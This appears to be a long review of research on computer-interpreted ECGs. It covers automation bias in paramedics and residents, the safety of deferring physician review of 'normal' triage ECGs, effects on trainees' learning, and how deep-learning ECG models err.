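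Few studies compare ECG readings made with and without the computer's message, and the most direct one tested paramedics instead of physicians. Pilbery and colleagues recruited British paramedics online and gave each of them 12 ambulance ECGs from a pool of 48. Half showed STEMI and half showed something that resembles it. The computer was right on half of each kind. Paramedics had 60 seconds to decide whether each ECG showed STEMI, with the computer's message visible on some and hidden on others. At least two weeks later, they read the same ECGs again with this reversed. The reference standard was the agreement of two senior emergency doctors.

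The 150 paramedics who finished made 1,800 pairs of decisions.

| | Correct, message hidden | Correct, message visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 758 of 900 (84%) | 785 of 900 (87%) | +3.0 points |
| Computer wrong | 690 of 900 (77%) | 639 of 900 (71%) | −5.7 points |

(One of the paper's tables gives 471 incorrect answers for the wrong messages when hidden. The correct number is 210, since 690 of the 900 answers were right.)

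After adjustment for repeated answers from the same people and on the same ECGs, a wrong message lowered the odds of a correct answer by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). The benefit of a right message was less certain because the confidence interval included no effect (odds ratio 1.80, interval 0.84 to 4.91).

Paramedics could answer only STEMI or not STEMI, so whenever they misread an ECG that the computer had also misread, they made the same mistake as the computer. This happened 261 times when they saw the computer's message and 210 times when they didn't, so about 80% of their agreement with the wrong messages would probably have occurred anyway. Seeing the messages led to a net increase of 51 errors in 900 decisions, equal to about 7% of the decisions that would otherwise have been correct. In the study by Tsai and colleagues, where residents read many kinds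 of ECG and could give any diagnosis, the same calculation gave 51%.

If a mistake does as much harm as a correction does good, computer messages on ECGs like these need to be right about 65% of the time for their benefit to equal their harm, compared with 36% in Tsai's experiment. The 65% is a rough estimate because the benefit of correct messages was measured imprecisely and the test included only STEMIs and ECGs that resemble them, which most ambulance patients don't have.

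The experiment was a feasibility study, and 104 of the 254 paramedics who enrolled did not finish. Its results show that wrong computer messages made paramedics less accurate about STEMI, but they combine false alarms with misses, so they don't show how many of the extra errors were heart attacks that paramedics missed after the computer failed to report them. Southern and Arnsten's experiment doesn't show this either, because it tested only a false report of ischemia.

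## Whether emergency physicians can wait to review ECGs the computer calls normal

A paramedic or physician who reads an ECG with the computer's message beside it can still disagree with the message. Some emergency departments have considered leaving ECGs that the computer calls normal unread until a physician sees the patient, which may be hours later, and a few have done so.

### The ten-minute rule

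*2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Management Guideline* (Rao, 2025) limits how long American physicians can wait by recommending that patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome have an ECG recorded and interpreted within ten minutes. The recommendation is in the guideline's strongest class, although the evidence for it comes from nonrandomized studies. Its formal wording doesn't specify who should interpret the ECG, but the accompanying text specifies "a trained clinician", so a computer reading alone would not be enough.

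To follow the rule, a technician takes each printout to a physician, who is usually busy with someone else. Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues timed this at one academic hospital, which recorded 1,768 triage ECGs in four months (*A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs*, 2021). Each ECG took a median of 2.8 minutes of a technician's time, and the physicians were interrupted an average of 14.6 times a day. The computer called 33.7% of the ECGs normal and another 11.2% "otherwise normal", meaning it found only something minor, such as a slow sinus rhythm. If both kinds could wait, the physicians would have six or seven fewer interruptions a day.

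### What six studies counted as a miss

Six studies have checked "normal" readings from emergency departments. Three tested GE's 12SL program. *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) used ECGs collected over 16 weeks at the University of North Carolina. *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) used ECGs collected over a year at Charles-Le Moyne Hospital in Quebec. Deutsch and colleagues ran the largest study, at Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts, and included "otherwise normal" readings.

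*Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department* (Winters, Dhillon and colleagues, 2022) is a retrospective study of the records of 989 patients. *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal* (Tabner, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is a pilot study from Derby, England. *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a Mindray machine in northwest England.

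| Study | "Normal" readings | Who or what judged them | Definition of a serious miss | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | Cardiologist, then two emergency physicians if the cardiologist disagreed with the computer | A finding that would change triage care | 1 |
| Tabner and colleagues | 40 | Two emergency physicians | A finding that would change triage care | 19 according to at least one physician, 5 according to both |
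| Winters and colleagues | 989 | Cardiologist and patient records | Catheterization within four hours of arrival | 0 |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | Emergency physician, cardiologist and patient records | A relevant change in emergency care | 3 |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | Cardiologist and patient records | STEMI on the cardiologist's reading, or a final diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome | 0 |
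| Stanley and colleagues | 153 | Two cardiologists | Neither cardiologist agreed that the ECG was normal | 9 |

The North Carolina and Derby studies examined nearly the same question but had opposite results. In North Carolina, the emergency physicians saw only the 13 ECGs on which a cardiologist had disagreed with the computer. One of the two physicians wanted one of those patients put in a bed immediately. According to *Triage ECGs*, a post on the emergency medicine blog REBEL EM, that patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day, so the study's only missed patient probably didn't need a bed immediately.

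The two Derby physicians reviewed all 40 ECGs without any information about the patients, and at least one of them wanted a change in 48% of cases. Some of the changes were mild, such as looking up an older ECG. The physicians agreed little more often than chance would predict. Each flagged about 30% of the ECGs on average, so by chance they would both flag the same ECG about 9% of the time. They did so 13% of the time. Tabner and colleagues conclude that physicians should keep reviewing every triage ECG immediately. But the patients in the study did not have chest pain, and the study didn't follow them to see whether any flagged ECGs mattered.

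Winters and colleagues found that cardiologists disagreed with the computer on 184 of the 989 ECGs, and that 60 of the differences were potentially clinically significant. Most of the 60 involved changes in the ST segment or T wave, ten involved possible ischemia, and three involved a long QT interval. Twenty-one of the patients with these 60 ECGs were admitted to the hospital. No patient in the study had a catheterization within four hours. According to the podcast Emergency Medical Minute, six had one later; one of them received three stents in an old bypass graft, and another had a new bypass.

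The four-hour limit makes this result less reassuring than it looks. A patient has an emergency catheterization only if someone suspects a blocked artery. If the computer and the physicians all miss the signs, the patient doesn't have one within four hours, and the study counts the "normal" reading as safe.

The Quebec study found the clearest cases in which waiting might have caused harm. Emergency physicians agreed with 97.8% of the "normal" readings and cardiologists with 98.7%. But two patients had emergency referrals for catheterization, and a third went urgently to the resuscitation area and had an angiogram the next day. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues describe the probability of such a change in care, one in 350, as very low.

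### Zero misses at Baystate

None of the 2,275 patients at Baystate had a STEMI or any other acute coronary syndrome, and 98.6% went home from the emergency department. Cardiologists disagreed with the computer on 74 ECGs but read none of them as STEMI. Deutsch and colleagues also planned to count readings of "consider ischemia" as misses, but they don't report how many of the 74 had that reading.

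It is surprising that none of so many patients had a heart attack. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026), 6.5% of 24,511 Swedish emergency patients with chest pain had a heart attack. An older study found that 7.9% of heart attack patients had a normal first ECG. If those percentages applied at Baystate, and 45% of all ECGs there were read as normal or otherwise normal, about 15 of the roughly 1,320 patients with chest pain would have had a heart attack. The Baystate patients were fairly young, with a median age of 47, which may explain part of the difference.

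Missing ECGs may explain some of the rest. Villarroel's study, which shares several authors with Deutsch's and apparently took place in the same department, found about 200 "normal" or "otherwise normal" readings a month. At that rate, the 23 months of recruitment at Baystate should have produced about 4,500, twice as many as Deutsch's study included. Technicians showed each ECG to a physician and put a copy in a collection box when they returned to triage. They may have skipped the copy more often when the physician was worried and wanted the patient in a bed at once.

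The study also had acknowledged limits. The researchers did not follow patients after the visit or look for blocked arteries that fail to meet STEMI criteria, and nine patients left without being seen. In a commentary for emergency physicians, DiFabio and Patel add that the study didn't check for other dangerous findings, such as the effects of abnormal electrolytes. This is a real concern, because six patients with "normal" readings in the study by Winters and colleagues had potassium levels above 6.0, high enough to cause a fatal rhythm. But a cardiologist saw a potentially significant change on only one of their ECGs, so a physician's immediate review would probably have missed most of the others too.

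### When the cardiologist also calls the ECG normal

Several of these studies use a cardiologist's reading as the reference standard. A cardiologist can say whether an ECG meets the criteria for STEMI but can't prove from the tracing that an artery is open.

McLaren's *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?* quotes the Quebec paper's account of a 68-year-old woman with chest pain whose first ECG the computer called normal. The emergency physician noticed ST elevation in several leads but called for catheterization only after a blood test showed raised troponin. Her final diagnosis was STEMI, which the paper calls contentious because the ECG did not meet STEMI criteria. A cardiologist who didn't know the diagnosis also read her first ECG as normal, so the computer was right if judged against the cardiologist's reading.

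McLaren argues that the standard should be the patient's outcome, and describes a 50-year-old who arrived after an hour of chest pain. The 12SL program labeled the ECG normal. An emergency physician reviewed it immediately, recognized signs of a blockage and called the catheterization team, although the first troponin result was normal. The angiogram showed a 99% blockage in a branch of the artery at the front of the heart. The cardiologist noted only nonspecific changes in the final reading of the ECG.

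McLaren is right that a study of missed blockages should look for blockages. The case is less convincing as evidence that any physician would have caught this blockage. McLaren and Stephen Smith, the emergency physician who founded the blog, have spent years studying subtle signs of blocked arteries, and readers of a blog post already know that there must be something to find on the ECG. The cardiologist in this case saw an abnormality but did not identify a heart attack.

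Smith, McLaren and colleagues also reviewed seven years of cases at two urban academic emergency departments, according to Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*. Of 394 patients whose hospital had activated its heart attack (STEMI) team and who needed treatment for a diseased artery, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the computer called normal or otherwise normal. Emergency physicians immediately recognized ischemia on more than a third of these ECGs, and those patients had their arteries reopened faster.

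The computer called the ECG "normal" in 4.1% of these heart attacks. The share of all "normal" readings that miss a heart attack is far smaller. The 4.1% probably underestimates the share of all blockages with a "normal" reading, because the review left out patients whose hospital never activated the STEMI team.

### How many normal readings a study needs

A study can find no misses because the computer makes none or because the sample is too small to include one. If the computer misses a serious problem in a proportion *p* of its "normal" readings, then the chance of finding no misses in *n* readings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a study excludes a miss rate if that rate would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. For a study with no misses, this requires

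*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

A study therefore needs about 3,000 "normal" readings with no misses to exclude a miss rate above one in 1,000, or about 4,700 if it finds one miss. None of the six studies is large enough.

| Study | "Normal" readings | Misses by the study's definition | Highest miss rate the study can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 1 | 1 in 47 |
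| Winters and colleagues | 989 | 0 | 1 in 330 |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 3 | 1 in 136 |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 0 | 1 in 760 |

(The Baystate paper gives a lower limit of 99.6% for the negative predictive value, which would allow one miss in 250. That is too pessimistic, since zero misses in 2,275 readings give about 99.8%, even by the slightly stricter method the paper used.)

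Together, the four studies found four misses in 4,537 readings, which can't exclude a miss rate of one in 500. That total mixes different definitions, and one of the four misses was the North Carolina patient with the normal stress test. The two studies without misses add up to 3,264 readings, just over the required number, but combining only those two would ignore the studies that found misses.

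The true rate can also be estimated from the other direction. In the Swedish study, 1.9% of emergency patients with chest pain had a blocked artery. If 4.1% of those had a "normal" reading, and 45% of all patients did, then

1.9% × 4.1% / 45% = 0.17%,

or about one blocked artery in every 580 "normal" readings. This combines figures from three countries and is only a rough guide, but it is close to the two emergency referrals for catheterization among the 1,051 Quebec patients. If it is about right, no study of chest pain patients will exclude a miss rate of one in 1,000, however large it is, because the true rate is higher.

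The rate probably also differs between programs. *A middle-aged woman with chest pain and a "normal" ECG in triage*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, reports a comparison in which a conventional program called Veritas labeled 364 emergency ECGs normal, missing emergencies in five of them, or one in 73. The post doesn't define an emergency, and Smith was working with a company that makes competing software. Still, a department that uses a different program can't assume the results for 12SL apply to it.

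A program can miss most blockages and still have a high negative predictive value, because most patients with chest pain don't have a blocked artery. In Sweden, the Glasgow program's heart attack statements identified only 32% of the blockages, yet their negative predictive value was 99%. A program that never reported a heart attack would have had a negative predictive value of 98%. Many of the patients the Glasgow program missed presumably had some other abnormality on the printout, so not all of them would have been left waiting with a "normal" reading. Even so, the main result in North Carolina, a negative predictive value of 99%, is weak evidence of how many blockages a program finds.

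### What interruptions cost

The best argument for waiting is that nearly all of these interruptions achieve nothing. In Quebec, physicians reviewed 1,048 "normal" ECGs without changing the patient's care in any relevant way. Each review interrupted their work with another patient and might have made them forget a drug allergy or a test result.

It is unclear how often this harms the other patient. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* (Soares, Price and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier research on interruptions. Observational studies link them to errors in emergency physicians' work, in order entry and in pharmacies, but experiments on ordering drugs, performing surgery and making clinical decisions found no such link.

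In one experiment, 35 emergency physicians watched videos of patients' cases and had to interpret an ECG, X-ray or laboratory result every minute, with 15 seconds for each. They correctly judged whether an ECG showed STEMI 89% of the time when interrupted and 91% of the time when they read the ECGs without interruption, a difference that was not statistically significant. Interruptions did reduce accuracy on the ECGs that physicians felt unsure about. The experiment was mainly about errors in reading the ECG, so it doesn't show how much interruptions harm the physician's work on the interrupted task.

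Deferring "normal" ECGs would also remove only a small share of interruptions. Soares and colleagues cite five to 15 interruptions an hour for each emergency physician. Even at five an hour, one physician post staffed around the clock has 120 a day, so removing six or seven would cut them by about 5%. The percentage would be smaller in a department with several physicians on duty. In *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?*, Clay Smith (2022) suggests reducing pop-up messages in electronic records instead. That seems sensible, since few of those messages can reveal a blocked artery.

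### What a delay costs

The main argument against waiting is that a rare miss can kill the patient. *A middle-aged woman with chest pain* describes a patient whose ECG the 12SL program called "Sinus bradycardia. Normal ECG." Nobody showed the ECG to a physician. She collapsed in cardiac arrest in the triage area, but the staff resuscitated her and she survived without brain damage. The main artery at the front of her heart was completely blocked.

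Smith acknowledges that this ECG looks normal at first glance, but uses a formula based on four measurements to show that it isn't. An ordinary emergency physician might well have agreed with the computer and sent her back to the waiting room. *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as "Normal"*, another post on the blog, describes a case in which looking at the tracing clearly did help. A 30-year-old man had severe chest pain and a "normal" reading. The tracing worried the physician, who ordered another, and 15 minutes later it showed an obvious STEMI. An angiogram found a completely blocked artery.

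Smith and colleagues described 42 such patients in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025). All had a blocked or recently blocked artery and at least one ECG that a conventional program labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal". Four of the ECGs met STEMI criteria. These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often. The researchers included only patients whose ECGs Smith had recognized as showing a blockage, most of them posted on the blog over ten years, and nobody knows how many "normal" readings the same machines printed in that time. Smith and two coauthors also own shares in the company whose software the paper proposes as a better alternative.

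To compare the two risks roughly, suppose 10,000 patients with chest pain have "normal" readings. About 17 of them, or one in 580, have a blocked artery. If physicians identify a little over a third of these by reviewing the ECGs immediately, as in the seven-year review, about six patients benefit. According to Rao, each 30-minute delay in reopening the artery is associated with a 7.5% relative increase in the risk of dying within a year. At that rate, a two-hour wait would increase the risk by about a third. If 10% of such patients would die within a year without the wait, the wait would cause 0.2 additional deaths among the six.

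That is one extra death for every 50,000 "normal" readings. The estimate doesn't count the heart muscle survivors lose, or any cardiac arrests that would have been easier to treat in a monitored bed. It could be too high, since a blood test or a second ECG might reveal some of the blockages within the two hours. Waiting would save lives overall only if 50,000 interruptions cause more than about one death among the other patients. That is possible, but no study has measured how many deaths the interruptions cause.

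Patients still need watching after a correct "normal" reading. Rao cites an American registry in which 11% of STEMI patients had a first ECG that did not show the heart attack. In 72.4% of these patients, a later ECG showed it within 90 minutes. The guideline therefore recommends repeating the ECG, especially if the pain continues. A department that lets "normal" ECGs wait would still have to repeat them, and someone would have to notice if a patient in the waiting room got worse.

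### A decision made before anyone looks

In ordinary automation bias, a physician influenced by a wrong computer reading has the tracing in hand and may still notice the error. Under a deferral protocol, no physician looks at a tracing the computer calls normal before seeing the patient, so every false "normal" reading is accepted until then, however skilled the physicians are.

A department that openly decides to let physicians wait to review "normal" ECGs can study its own "normal" readings, set the miss rate it will tolerate and stop if the results are worse than expected. At the rate Villarroel and colleagues found, it would collect 3,000 of these readings in about 15 months. A physician who gradually stops checking "normal" ECGs makes the same decision without these safeguards.

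But a protocol also makes the department depend on software details that few of its physicians know about. For example, turning on GE's optional screening criteria could suppress weaker statements about possible infarcts, changing some readings from "abnormal" to "normal" and delaying physicians' review of those ECGs. A software update could do the same.

A physician who reads the ECG after a wait may also read it less carefully, because the computer has called it normal and the department has treated it as unimportant. None of the six studies tested this. At Baystate and in Quebec, emergency physicians reviewed the ECGs right away, so those studies show what happens to patients with "normal" readings when review is immediate.

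Stanley and colleagues report that some British departments already let "normal" ECGs wait for review, and that their own hospital introduced such a protocol. They report a negative predictive value of 94.1% for a "normal" reading, counting a reading as correct if either of two cardiologists agreed with it. Both cardiologists agreed with 69.3% of the "normal" readings. The researchers judged that none of the disputed ECGs would have needed immediate review.

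They also compared five days before the change with five days after it. The average time from the ECG to arrival in the hospital's same-day care unit fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4. Skipping a review that takes a few minutes can't save six and a half hours, so most of the improvement must have had other causes. Possible causes include differences in how busy the hospital was and the new record system, which the researchers say made the recorded times less reliable. They did not report what happened to the patients whose ECGs had waited.

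## What computer readings do to people learning to read ECGs

Residents learn to read ECGs largely by reading them on the wards, where most come with a computer reading. A correct computer reading can help a resident with one ECG without teaching them anything about the next. Assisted performance (how well someone reads ECGs with the computer reading visible) can therefore differ from retained skill (how well they later read ECGs without it). Physicians need retained skill to notice that a computer reading is wrong.

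### How to tell retained skill from assisted performance

A trial could randomly assign learners to practice on the same ECGs with or without computer readings. Weeks or months later, everyone would take the same test without computer readings, and the scores would show whether practicing with them had helped or hindered learning. Another test that included some wrong computer readings would show which group was better at catching the computer's errors.

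The delay matters because people quickly forget much of what they learn about ECGs. In *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills*, 203 medical students took a web tutorial, and their average score rose from 52.7 to 68.4. Among students who took another test two to four weeks later, the average fell from 67.4 to 60.2, a loss of about half the gain. Among those who took it after 10 to 12 weeks, the average fell from 71.4 to 60.8.

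Neither of the large studies by Kashou and colleagues was designed to show how practicing with computer readings affects learning. In the 2023 study, nobody took a further test without the computer readings. EDUCATE retested participants after four months, and those who had used a question bank, lectures or both had gained 10 to 11 points, but the trial didn't compare practice with and without computer readings.

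A trial the size of EDUCATE, which ended with 863 participants in four groups of about 216, could have made the comparison. Judging from EDUCATE's confidence intervals, comparing two groups of that size would have a good chance of detecting a difference of four or five points in retained skill. Detecting a three-point difference would take roughly 450 people per group.

### The argument that computer readings teach

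*Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) lists better ECG reading among the computer's possible long-term benefits. Two primary care physicians and two experts read 115 ECGs from a hospital in Gainesville, Florida, then read them again with the computer readings attached. The primary care physicians changed 45% of their interpretations. Of the individual changes, 90% brought them closer to the computer, 50% closer to the experts and 17% further from the experts.

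These figures describe how well the physicians read ECGs with the computer's help. Grauer and colleagues did not test the physicians later on new ECGs without the computer, so the suggested long-term benefit was untested. In an editorial comment on the paper, Paul Young warned that physicians who depended on the computer alone could make serious errors.

Kashou now makes a stronger case for using computer readings in teaching, arguing in GE HealthCare's article on when ECG algorithms help that they give trainees immediate feedback, so trainees can check their interpretations and correct their mistakes. According to GE HealthCare's *The ECG*, a cardiology task force suggested in 2015 that trainees interpret 3,000 to 3,500 ECGs over three years. Few supervisors could discuss that many with each trainee, but the computer provides a reading of every one immediately.

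But some of the computer's feedback is wrong. If a program misreads the rhythm on 12% of ECGs, as in Shah and Rubin's study, a trainee who reads 3,000 will see about 360 wrong rhythm readings. Some of these will confirm the trainee's own mistakes. When residents in Tsai's experiment didn't see the computer's reading, they made the same error as the computer about a third of the time. Other wrong readings will contradict a trainee who has the right answer.

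The computer's corrections also become less reliable as the trainee improves. The earlier calculation showed that even an accurate program is usually right when it disagrees with an average resident but usually wrong when it disagrees with an excellent reader. A good program could therefore be useful for teaching beginners but not advanced trainees, although beginners are also the least able to tell which corrections to ignore.

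Some of the research that GE HealthCare cites in support of computer feedback is about teaching software rather than the programs in ECG machines. In one study, medical students who received automated feedback after each practice case needed an average of 34 cases and 112 minutes of training to score 75% on a rhythm exam. Teaching software can mark a student's answer against a diagnosis that an expert has already checked, which the program in an ECG machine does not have.

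### The worry that trainees never acquire the skill

BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainees should attempt a diagnosis themselves first. Trainees who always start from an AI system's list of possible diagnoses get practice in supervising its output but not in working out an explanation, and may never learn to do so, which the article calls never-skilling. Natali (2025) similarly distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an existing skill, from "upskilling inhibition", in which reliance on AI keeps people from developing a skill. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that adds mis-skilling, in which trainees adopt the AI's errors.

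All three publications are about AI in medicine generally, but the same things could happen with ECGs. A resident who always sees the computer's reading of "atrial fibrillation" before looking for P waves gets little practice at finding them. If the computer repeatedly gives that diagnosis for sinus rhythms with premature beats, the resident may also learn to mistake those rhythms for atrial fibrillation.

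Kashou shares some of this worry. Rafie, Kashou and Noseworthy write in a review that clinicians rely on computer analysis so much that their ECG literacy is waning. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2024) also write in *Bridging ECG learning with emerging technologies* that new ECG technology might erode knowledge and skill. This is compatible with Kashou's argument about feedback, because a computer reading could help trainees learn if they see it after making a diagnosis but hold them back if they see it before.

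Nobody seems to have directly measured whether clinicians have become worse at reading ECGs. Low scores on today's ECG tests don't show a decline, because earlier generations may have scored just as badly. Researchers would have to give the same test to comparable groups of clinicians years apart. Even if they found a decline, computer readings might not be the cause, since CT, MRI and ultrasound now take up teaching time that could go to ECGs.

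Surveys also leave it unclear whether computer readings hinder learning. In one that GE HealthCare cites, nearly three-quarters of internal medicine residents said they lacked confidence in reading ECGs, and 30% said they often relied on the automated interpretation. Their reliance may have kept them from learning, or they may have relied on the computer because they had not learned yet.

### Experiments with other medical images

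No published study appears to have trained students or residents with computer readings of ECGs and then tested them without the readings after a delay, so the effect on learning is largely unmeasured.

The closest experiment used CT scans of the lungs. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 336 medical trainees who were new to radiology from a Chinese teaching hospital. After a lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half the trainees, the workshop included an AI system's output, which outlined the suspicious nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features such as the nodule's volume. The trainees then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant, and half of each group had the AI's help. Tissue from surgery confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change confirmed the benign nodules. The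 AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

| | Accuracy without AI in the test | Accuracy with AI in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Among trainees whose workshop had no AI, having AI in the test raised accuracy by 7.7 points, which shows its effect on performance with help. Having AI in the workshop raised accuracy in the unaided test by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), so the trainees had learned something from it. In a second experiment, with 240 other novices, those who had AI help on the first 15 scans but not the last 15 did better on the last 15 than those who had never had it.

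These results are good evidence that AI assistance doesn't always prevent learning. But the trainees apparently took the test right after the workshop. If the 3.2-point advantage faded as quickly as the gains from the ECG tutorial, less than two points would remain after a month. The trainees also saw where the nodule was and what its features were, while a computer reading of an ECG usually gives only the diagnosis and some measurements.

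Training with the AI did not clearly help the novices catch its errors. On the five scans it got wrong, those who had trained with it rejected its answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the others. He and colleagues did find a difference (81% against 71%) when they counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. But under this rule, 13 of its 30 answers count as wrong instead of five. The additional errors must be cancers to which the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%, so a novice who believed the displayed probability could be counted as rejecting the AI's answer.

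Research from other fields, reviewed by He and colleagues, suggests that the kind of help matters. Students who used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to math problems did worse once they lost access to it. Across several studies, the harm was smaller for people who received only hints or partial answers. But professional Go players improved their own play after observing the moves of a superhuman AI. A computer reading is more like a complete solution than a hint, and trainees usually see it before attempting a diagnosis.

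*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) describes a pilot study in which trainees and junior radiologists went through four rounds of training and exams. On a fixed set of 200 cases, the less experienced group detected 68% to 72% of the clefts if they had trained with AI and 55% to 63% if they had not. However, the paper describes some of the exam results as achieved with the AI's assistance, so it is unclear whether the scores measure retained skill. Studies also commonly measure confidence instead of skill. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, a study of medical students learning heart ultrasound with AI guidance mainly measured how confident they felt afterwards.

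### Covering the report first

Grauer, whom McLaren quotes, now gives novices and experts different advice. Experts can look at the computer reading before or after the tracing, and can spend little time on the heart rate, intervals and axis. Non-experts should first cover the computer reading, interpret the tracing themselves and then compare the two interpretations. This would let trainees make a first attempt on their own and still get the feedback that Kashou values.

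The advice is sensible, but no trial seems to have tested it as a teaching method. Grauer and Kashou were both authors of EDUCATE, which could have included such a test. In the Siena experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, novices who wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the computer's advice ended up 20 points less accurate than those who saw the advice from the start. The experiment measured accuracy with the computer's help, and the novices who did worse that day might still have read new ECGs better a month later. Trainees can avoid possible harm to patients by practicing on old ECGs whose diagnoses experts have already confirmed.

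In *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module* (2020), Krasne, Stevens and colleagues tested practice of this kind on medical students and emergency medicine residents at two Los Angeles institutions. The learner has 30 seconds to choose a diagnosis for each tracing. The module then shows the correct answer, which two emergency physicians have confirmed, and points out the relevant features. It presents a kind of ECG more often if the learner misreads it or answers slowly. On average, the groups took between 46 and 88 minutes to finish. In one group of 25 students, accuracy rose from 45% before training to 80% after.

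Much of the improvement lasted. About a year later, people who had used the module were more accurate than colleagues at the same stage of training who had not, although the difference was not statistically significant for third-year residents (p = 0.07). The students' accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points a year. Ordinary hospital work seems to have taught students much less than the module did. Before using it, fourth-year students who had completed their hospital rotations scored little better than third-year students starting their internal medicine rotation.

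Krasne and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to use the module, and one of them founded the company that develops the teaching method. They also didn't compare answering first with seeing the answer first, so the benefit may have come simply from studying a few hundred well-chosen ECGs. The module covered 15 diagnoses but left out atrial fibrillation and other arrhythmias, where computer readings are often wrong and a trainee would most need to overrule them.

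## Whether deep-learning models change how physicians rely on the computer

A physician who overrules a computer reading has usually found something on the tracing that contradicts it, such as clear P waves when the computer reported atrial fibrillation. Some deep-learning models make the same diagnoses as the older programs, and physicians can check those diagnoses in the same way. Others predict conditions that no cardiologist can see on an ECG, such as a weak heart muscle, so a physician can't find a mistake by studying the tracing more carefully.

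### How a model learns from labeled ECGs

A deep-learning model learns from many ECGs that its developers have labeled with the answer they want it to give, instead of applying criteria that people wrote. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), Tsai, Lin and colleagues used a model trained on ECGs paired with echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. The scans supplied each patient's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. For Queen of Hearts, a model for detecting blocked arteries, the manufacturer Powerful Medical reports using millions of ECGs from patients with chest pain, with labels based on angiograms or blood tests.

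The developers then divide the ECGs into a training set, a validation set and a test set. All ECGs from one patient have to go into the same set, or the model could score well by recognizing a patient from training. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) followed this rule in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* when they built a small model to predict a patient's sex from the ECG. They used 5,000 ECGs for training and 200 for validation.

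The model itself is a long calculation that turns the voltages of an ECG into a probability. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, software compares each probability *p* with the label and calculates a penalty. A common choice is

penalty = −ln(*p*) if the patient has the condition, and −ln(1 − *p*) if not.

For a patient who has a weak heart, the penalty is 1.20 if the model gives a probability of 30% and 0.11 if it gives 90%. The software changes every weight slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this for all the training ECGs, often hundreds of times. Storås and colleagues went through their training ECGs 1,000 times and kept the version of the model that did best on the validation set. Nobody has to program in a definition of a P wave or an ST segment.

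Finally, the developers choose a threshold above which the model raises an alert. In the study by Tsai, Lin and colleagues, the threshold gave a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 89.1% for detecting an ejection fraction of 50% or less. When a new ECG arrives, the hospital's computer runs the model with its weights fixed and compares the result with the threshold.

### How the errors differ from those of written criteria

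When slight drift makes a rule-based program miss an inferior heart attack, an engineer can find the criterion that failed. A deep-learning model has no such criterion, because its answer depends on all the weights together. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that the answer may also depend on things unrelated to the heart, such as chance correlations, artifacts and patterns peculiar to one dataset. Suppose a hospital records its sickest patients on one kind of machine, whose filter changes the signal slightly. A model could learn to recognize the filter, and would then do well on test ECGs from that hospital but badly elsewhere.

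Testing a model on patients from another hospital can expose this kind of error. The American College of Cardiology's *AI Model Shows High Accuracy in Heart Attack Detection* (2025) describes a model trained on almost 145,000 emergency visits at one American center to predict who would need an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers tested it on more than 35,000 other visits there and more than 18,000 at a center in Germany.

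Wrong labels are another source of error. If the labels come from reports that physicians have signed, they include computer errors that nobody corrected, like those in the chart reviews of atrial fibrillation. A model trained on such reports would learn to repeat some of those errors, and a test against similar reports would count those errors as correct. Labels from angiograms or echocardiograms avoid this problem.

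A model's accuracy can also vary between groups of patients. A model built by Storås and colleagues identified the patient's sex correctly on 80% of normal ECGs but only 71% of ECGs showing a heart attack, and it was more accurate for men than for women. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* doubted that results from controlled studies would hold in everyday use. The paper recommends testing models with different machines, noisy signals and misplaced electrodes, and in places where the disease is rare.

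### Predictions that no reader can check

| Prediction | What a reader can check on the ECG | What can settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | P waves and the spacing of the beats | Usually the ECG itself |
| Blocked coronary artery | ST segments, T waves and subtler signs that some physicians don't know | Coronary angiogram |
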